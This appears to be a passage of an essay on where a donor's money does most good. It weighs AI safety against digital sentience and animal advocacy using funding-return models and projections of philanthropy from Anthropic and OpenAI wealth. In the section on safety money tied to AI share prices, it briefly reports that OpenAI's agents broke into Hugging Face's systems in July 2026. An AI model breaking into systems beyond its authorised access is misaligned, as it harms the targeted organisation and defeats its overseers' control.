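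The first grants in a neglected field also produce information, which can be worth more than their direct results. Suppose AI safety work does 8 units of good per million dollars. Work on digital sentience has a 20 per cent chance of doing 30 units per million over its next $10 million, and an 80 per cent chance of doing 1. That is an expected 6.8 units per million, so a donor who ignored the value of information would give to AI safety.

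Now suppose that her million pays for a pilot that shows which case is true, and that funders then move $10 million if the news is good. They gain 22 units for each million they move, or 220 in all. A 20 per cent chance of 220 units is worth 44, so the pilot is worth about 51 units altogether. Few pilots are that decisive. But the gift beats AI safety even if there is only a 3 per cent chance that it reveals the answer and that funders act on it:

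6.8 + 0.03 × 44 ≈ 8.1

For this to work, the pilot has to produce a result that could change somebody's mind. A study of whether models' self-reports track their internal states might do so, since a clear failure would give funders a reason to stop relying on interviews with models. Another general essay on AI consciousness probably would not. The benefit also shrinks as funders learn more, and research funded by the Digital Sentience Consortium's 2025 grants should already answer some of the easier questions. Pilots in unexplored parts of AI safety can also provide information, though each is less likely to change the direction of such a large field.

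Forethought also argues that when hardly anyone has worked on a problem, a donor can't be confident that progress is impossible, so she should give some weight to the chance that it is fairly easy. That chance is enough to justify investigating how tractable the problem is, but not, by itself, a large programme.

No one appears to have tested whether neglected causes do more good per dollar. A researcher would need a sample of causes or interventions, their budgets at some past date, and independent estimates of what extra money achieved afterwards. The scores 80,000 Hours publishes could not serve as those estimates, because a small budget raises a cause's score. A sample of causes that funders chose to support would also be misleading, because it would leave out neglected causes that failed.

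The closest thing to evidence is a few success stories. Forethought recalls that about a decade ago, a donor worried about AI takeover had almost nobody to fund except two institutes, and that its own authors doubted anyone could make much progress. Dozens of strong organisations now work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics. This shows that a tiny, speculative field can become workable, but not how often that happens.

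### The case for improving the future over securing it

Forethought's "Better Futures" series contains perhaps the most developed recent argument that neglect favours work outside AI safety. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates two ways to improve the long-term future. Work on survival makes a near-total loss of its value less likely, whether through extinction or through a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals. Work on flourishing makes the future better if civilisation avoids such a loss. Forethought multiplies the two:

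expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability of survival in this sense. F is the expected value of the future given survival, on a scale where 1 is the best future people could feasibly reach. MacAskill illustrates this with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own views. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making a surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

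Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, counting both money and the quality of the labour, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences "approximately cancel out". If they do, the case for prioritising flourishing over survival depends on scale.

The cancellation is also very rough. Flourishing would have a tenfold advantage if it were 100 times as neglected but only 10 times less tractable, and a tenfold disadvantage if those numbers were reversed. After including the 36-fold difference in scale, the next dollar for flourishing could do between 3.6 and 360 times as much good as the next dollar for survival. Forethought's lowest estimate for the difference in scale is 1.9, which would lower the bottom of that range to 0.19. MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are in the same ballpark, and he regards doubts about tractability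 as the best argument against his view.

Forethought expects flourishing to remain neglected because most people have little personal interest in it. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people settle distant star systems wisely, for example, but people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. US government agencies value such reductions at about $10 million per life saved. On that basis, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Forethought doesn't expect the country to spend that much, but it thinks fear will increase spending on prevention as the dangers become obvious.

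The trillion-dollar figure is extrapolated from a number that officials use for much smaller risks, such as a dangerous road junction, so it is a poor forecast of public spending. Forethought also admits that the lack of demand counts against the work as well as for it. It may be much easier to alert people to a danger they already fear than to make them care about something new. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic by itself, whereas rights for AI systems would need legislation and perhaps international agreement. But a proposal on an issue nobody cares about may meet little resistance.

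One objection is that work on flourishing may not be neglected. A participant in *Discussion Thread*, from a forum debate about survival and the value of the future, observed that ordinary foreign aid and government reform could count as improving the future, while work on extinction risk is a small field. By that definition, flourishing receives far more money than survival. Forethought could answer that little of this money is aimed at the very long run, but it would then have to defend its choice of which spending to count, as Anthis had to with animal charities.

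A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought that the people building AI must already be aiming at flourishing. The author replied that this depends on what they are doing, since preventing a takeover by an AI with worthless goals is work on survival. He agreed that using AI well is among the best ways to reach a flourishing future. If AI companies pursue that aim effectively, their budgets would make parts of the field much less neglected than they appear from charitable grants alone.

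Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* concedes that the case "stands or falls" with how compelling its concrete actions are. The areas MacAskill finds promising include the rights of digital beings, preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI systems good values and deciding who may use resources in space. A donor who accepts his whole argument could therefore fund work on preventing AI-enabled coups, which is still AI safety, and never fund work on digital sentience.

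In August 2025, Forethought advised that private money would go especially far in areas of flourishing that Coefficient Giving would not want to fund. Less than two months later, Good Ventures said it was open to funding work on digital minds. A donor relying on that advice should now ask Coefficient Giving which other areas it still does not want to fund.

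## How rising stakes and money expected later change the value of a grant now

Even a correct 2024 estimate of the value of an AI safety grant would need updating now. In the returns formula, k · x^(−η), funding (x) has grown, but k (importance and tractability) may also have risen if AI has advanced faster than people expected. A higher k would raise the whole returns curve.

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to grow sixfold between 2024 and 2026. k has to rise by a factor of 6^η to offset that growth.

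| η | Rise in k that cancels sixfold growth | Highest 2024 probability that leaves room for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 times | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 times | 41% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 times | 64% |

The last column applies if k rose only because dangerous AI now seems more likely to arrive soon. Suppose a safety grant does good only if such AI arrives within ten years. Someone who put the chance at 10 per cent in 2024 and puts it at 60 per cent now should value the grant six times as highly. Someone who already put it at 50 per cent can at most double her estimate of the grant's value, which offsets the growth in funding only if returns fall slowly. People who already expected dangerous AI soon therefore have the least reason to think that recent news has offset that growth.

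News of this kind is one of Coefficient Giving's main reasons for hurrying. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects advanced AI sooner because of rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, and the leading companies' revenue growth. The same person also thinks most of the organisation's work is worth doing even if advanced AI is a long way off. If so, the work was already valuable before the news, and k has probably risen by less than one would expect from the change in probability.

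A shorter wait also affects tractability, since a research programme that needs ten years is worth little if the danger arrives in three. But it also leaves less time for other funders to spend. Suppose a field expected to spend $100 million a year for 20 years before dangerous AI arrived, or $2 billion in total. It now spends $600 million a year but has only five years left, for a total of $3 billion. If the good done rises with the logarithm of total spending before the deadline, the next dollar does 67 per cent as much good as before. Comparing only annual spending would give 17 per cent.

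### What the same news means for the smaller fields

To choose between AI safety and digital sentience, a donor needs to know how the ratio of their k's has changed. If faster progress tripled both, she has no new reason to prefer either field. Much of the news about AI progress seems to affect both, because when capable AI systems arrive sooner and in larger numbers, people must also decide sooner how to treat them.

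A donor who shares Anil Seth's doubts about whether computers can be conscious should give digital sentience a lower k in both 2024 and 2026, but those doubts are no reason to think its k grew by a smaller factor between those years.

Tractability may have risen more in AI safety than in digital sentience, because AI agents probably help safety research more. If k tripled for AI safety and doubled for digital sentience, while funding rose sixfold for safety and threefold for digital sentience, then with logarithmic returns digital sentience would still become a third more attractive relative to safety. At η = 0.5, it would become about 6 per cent less attractive.

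An animal advocacy campaign that changes attitudes over 30 years may finish too late if developers settle the values of powerful AI systems within five. The same possibility makes work on how those systems treat animals more urgent, so a donor should not apply the same adjustment to all animal advocacy grants.

### The money expected from AI companies

Donors giving now also have to consider money that has not arrived yet. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's seven founders and Anthropic's employees had about $370 billion for charity between them. If they spend 10 per cent of it a year, they will give $37 billion annually. If both companies double in value and the donors spend 15 per cent, they will give about $100 billion a year. Americans give around $600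 billion a year to all causes.

Her largest item was the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI. For Anthropic's founders, she multiplied the company's value by an assumed 13 per cent stake and by the 80 per cent of their wealth they have pledged. For its employees, she started from an outside estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion, and raised it to $60 billion because the company's value had since reached $900 billion.

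Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including those it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has delayed its own listing to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors showed less interest than OpenAI had hoped, and that the company cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

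Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, explains what Anthropic's listing means for charity. Her figures can be used to update Ransohoff's total. They also include a source of money that did not exist in May, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has given shares equal to 5 per cent of its stock.

| Source of money | Ransohoff, May 2026 | At later prices |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $325 billion, at the valuation OpenAI is seeking |
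| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $112 billion, at the offer price |
| Anthropic's employees, with company matching | $60 billion | $66 billion, at the offer price |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | – | $70 billion, at the offer price |
| Total | $370 billion | about $573 billion |

The total has grown by more than half in about six months, though investors have not yet agreed to OpenAI's price. Market movements could reverse the increase just as fast. Between 19 and 23 November, a fall in Anthropic's share price cut the combined value of the employees' pledges, the company's matching and the Public Benefit Fund by $12 billion, about eight times a cautious estimate of all philanthropic AI safety funding for 2026.

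The founders' part is also uncertain because their pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the company's own filing, as Sataua (2026) noted before the listing in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The founders may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027, and the Public Benefit Fund has announced no timetable for its grants. Little of this money can therefore reach charities before the second half of 2027.

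No one knows how fast the donors will spend, either. Ransohoff chose 10 per cent because foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor gets the tax benefit at once and chooses the charities later, pay out 20 to 25 per cent. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held in July 2026, the political theorist Rob Reich objected that wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At 1.5 per cent, $370 billion would yield less than $6 billion a year. Both rates could be right, because Reich's seems to describe giving from personal wealth and Ransohoff's describes spending from money already set aside for charity. The money the founders have pledged is still personal wealth.

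In the same discussion, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving thought 10 per cent was plausible, but that the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single estimate suggests. He also noted that the United States cut its foreign aid by roughly $40 billion a year in 2025. The new donors could use all the money Ransohoff expects from them to replace that aid, leaving nothing for AI safety.

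### When safety money depends on AI share prices

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points to a risk in this source of money. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, helped to investigate. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has so far come from a Facebook fortune, but the next wave will come from shares in the companies that groups like Redwood examine. TNW argues that if those shares fall, there will be less money for scrutiny at a time when the need for it is growing.

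How a fall in AI shares changes the value of the next safety dollar depends on why they fall. If a serious accident frightens investors, k rises while x falls, and that dollar becomes much more valuable. If investors lose interest because AI has stopped improving, the danger and the money both shrink, and its value may hardly change. A donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI could keep part of her million in reserve for the first case, when people who hold AI shares could not give.

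### How much AI safety could use in 2028

Ransohoff estimated charitable spending on all causes. Pierre Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate how much would reach AI safety. He started with the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then made assumptions about when they could sell, what share they would pay out each year and how much of that would go to AI safety in a strict sense. He offers the result as a scenario to argue about, not a forecast.

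In his central case, AI safety funding is $0.41 billion in 2027, and donors want to give nearly 17 times as much, $6.84 billion, in 2028. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of that. By the end of 2032, donors would have about $20 billion waiting to be given, and in 2033 the field would become able to use the full amount they want to give each year.

The model starts from $0.22 billion of funding in 2025, which looks too low. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which exceeds what the model allows the whole field to use in 2028. Multi-year grants explain part of the difference. If every grant lasts three years, grantees spent just under $200 million of Coefficient Giving's money in 2025. Adding roughly $160 million from other funders gives a better starting figure of about $350 million. Chuzeville's strict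 definition may exclude some of the security and field-building work in these totals.

If the field starts from $350 million and grows as fast as the model assumes, it could use about $1.5 billion in 2028 and the full $6.84 billion target in 2032, a year earlier than in the original scenario. However, that target counts money from only two sources. Coefficient Giving and the other existing funders could supply the whole $1.5 billion. If they keep giving that much, the total available in 2028 is about $8.3 billion, and the field could not use the full amount until 2033, as in the original scenario.

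The main conclusion therefore holds with a better starting figure, but it still depends on guesses about the donors. In the central case, the OpenAI Foundation gives AI safety $3.17 billion a year, nearly 13 times the $250 million that Manifund expects from it in 2026. The founders' pledge is worth over 40 per cent more at the offer price than Chuzeville assumed, so his figure for the founders may be too low. The estimate of how much money the field can use is just as uncertain, because it would rise if AI agents took over much of the research.

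### Giving before the money arrives

If this money is coming, a donor could draw two opposite lessons. One, drawn by Coefficient Giving, is that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. A donor who funds a new team now might enable later donors to spend much larger sums well.

Suppose an ordinary safety grant does 5 units of good per million dollars. A million spent on founding a new organisation does only 2 units directly, but by 2028 the organisation is ready to use $5 million from the new donors. That money does 5 units per million there, instead of the 2 it would have done in the donors' next-best project. The gain is 15 units, which makes 17 in all. If the new money never comes, the gift does just 2 units. Founding the organisation is the better choice if the chance that the money arrives, and reaches this organisation,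 is above 20 per cent:

2 + 15 × 0.2 = 5

The calculation leaves out the risk to the people funded. Some who left secure jobs to start safety projects in 2022 lost their funding when FTX collapsed. The donor can reduce this risk by funding two years instead of one, or by choosing founders who could easily return to their old careers.

Money expected later is also a reason to give elsewhere now, because it will fill the gap in AI safety, but a donor who expects advanced AI soon should be less willing to leave safety projects to later funders. If the new donors would pay for a project in 2029 anyway, a gift that starts it in 2027 buys two extra years of work. The value of those years depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives in 2037, the project has ten years instead of eight, which is a modest gain, but if it arrives in 2030, the project has three years instead of one.

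She could also invest her million and give it to AI safety in 2028, but that looks like the worst choice if the expected funding arrives. If funding rose from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $8.3 billion in 2028, with logarithmic returns and no change in k, the next dollar would do 18 per cent as much good as it does today. Her savings would have to grow more than fivefold to make up for this. And if $8.3 billion were on offer but the field could use only $1.5 billion, another dollar for ordinary safety grants would just add to the money waiting to be spent.

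Some safety work may stay short of money even then. Critics expect donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic to favour technical research and to avoid groups that campaign to halt AI development. American tax law also makes it hard for foundations to support lobbying. A small donor who values such work could fund it now with less fear that someone else would soon have funded it anyway.

### Whether the new donors would fund moral circle work

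Future AI safety funding gives a donor a reason to choose digital sentience or animal advocacy only if the people giving it will not fund those fields too. Together the two fields could use perhaps $4 million to $16 million a year more than they have recently received. A very small share of the future donors' giving would cover this, since 0.05% of Ransohoff's $37 billion is $18.5 million.

Some signs suggest that the new donors will be interested in animals. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. He has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees, but thinks his contacts with the advisers who help donors plan their giving may matter more. His charity would benefit from such support, and his forecast covers animal advocacy in general,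 much of which may have no far-future aim.

There is less evidence about future funding for digital sentience. Anthropic already studies the welfare of its models, so its employees have had more reason than most people to think about the subject, but they may give their own money to quite different causes. The company's early gifts went to Bay Area charities such as a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme, and it has committed larger sums to research on the labour market and to a fellowship that places workers in nonprofits. One of its founders plans to donate to a government savings scheme for children. The founders have not decided who will receive most of the money they have pledged.

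Much may depend on who advises the new donors. Reich has found that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He suggests giving through an organisation such as Coefficient Giving, which now recommends some work on digital minds. Berger of Coefficient Giving expects well under half of the new money to follow his organisation's lead. About half of the new money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which will make its own choices.

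A gift that helps the field of digital sentience grow could pay off whether or not the new donors come. If they do, the field will need more organisations like Eleos to use their money. If they don't, it will still be short of secure jobs and mentors, though a new organisation would have to find other support after her grant ran out. Her gift would achieve much less if it went towards a salary that a newly rich Anthropic employee would otherwise pay in 2028. She should ask applicants what they could do with ten times their budget two years from now, and what they would have to build first.

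### Whether AI welfare can wait

In the 2024 debate about AI welfare, one participant argued that the problem could wait. If people lose control of advanced AI, they will have no say in how digital minds are treated. If they keep control, they can pause before making irreversible choices and think carefully about their values, a period some philosophers call the long reflection. They could then consult aligned AI systems that understand minds far better than today's researchers do. On this view, donors should fund safety now, because it makes such a period more likely, and leave AI welfare until then.

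Others replied that the long reflection might never happen, even if researchers solve alignment, because by then companies will have habits and business models and legislators will have passed laws. One participant suggested that within a few decades, digital minds might be so involved in social life that people would find it extremely difficult to undo their relationships with them. He also doubted how much AI advisers could help, since they might be good at drawing conclusions from our assumptions about consciousness but no better than we are at choosing them.

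A critic of this reply was somewhat sympathetic to it but did not think it made AI welfare a priority. He thought longtermists need to explain how work done today would improve the far future, and that they cannot tell which choices to make just from a warning that early choices may last. The supporter answered that safety researchers cannot describe exactly how AI would cause a catastrophe either, and that they are right to do preparatory work so that they are not learning the basics during a crisis. Another participant pointed out that safety researchers have published fairly detailed scenarios.

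A donor can roughly adjust k to account for the disagreement. Suppose she sees a 30 per cent chance that people lose control of AI, a 55 per cent chance that they keep control and later correct their early mistakes, and a 15 per cent chance that they keep control but their early choices stick. Digital sentience work changes the far future mainly in the last case. If she had assumed that early choices would stick whenever people kept control, she would have given that case a 70 per cent chance instead of 15, so she should divide the field's k by almost five.

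This could change her decision. Under logarithmic returns, the break-even ratio of AI safety's k to digital sentience's was 70 to 280 in 2025. Suppose she had put the actual ratio at 40, which favours digital sentience. The adjustment raises it to about 190, which is within the break-even range, so uncertainty about the budgets alone leaves the choice open. If she thought early choices were as likely to stick as to be corrected, she would only halve digital sentience's k. The ratio would then be 80, and digital sentience would still be ahead on most of the range.

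She could delay some AI welfare work and fund other work now. Work on theories of consciousness could probably wait for better tools, including AI systems that can do research. Work on laws is harder to postpone, because campaigners are already asking for a worldwide ban on legal personhood for AI. An international ban might take decades to repeal, and so might rights that a government had granted to systems with no experiences. Developers are also deciding now how to train models to talk about their own feelings, and the models' answers may shape what the public believes. Her million could pay lawyers and researchers to work for several years on rules that governments and companies would have to review as the evidence improved.
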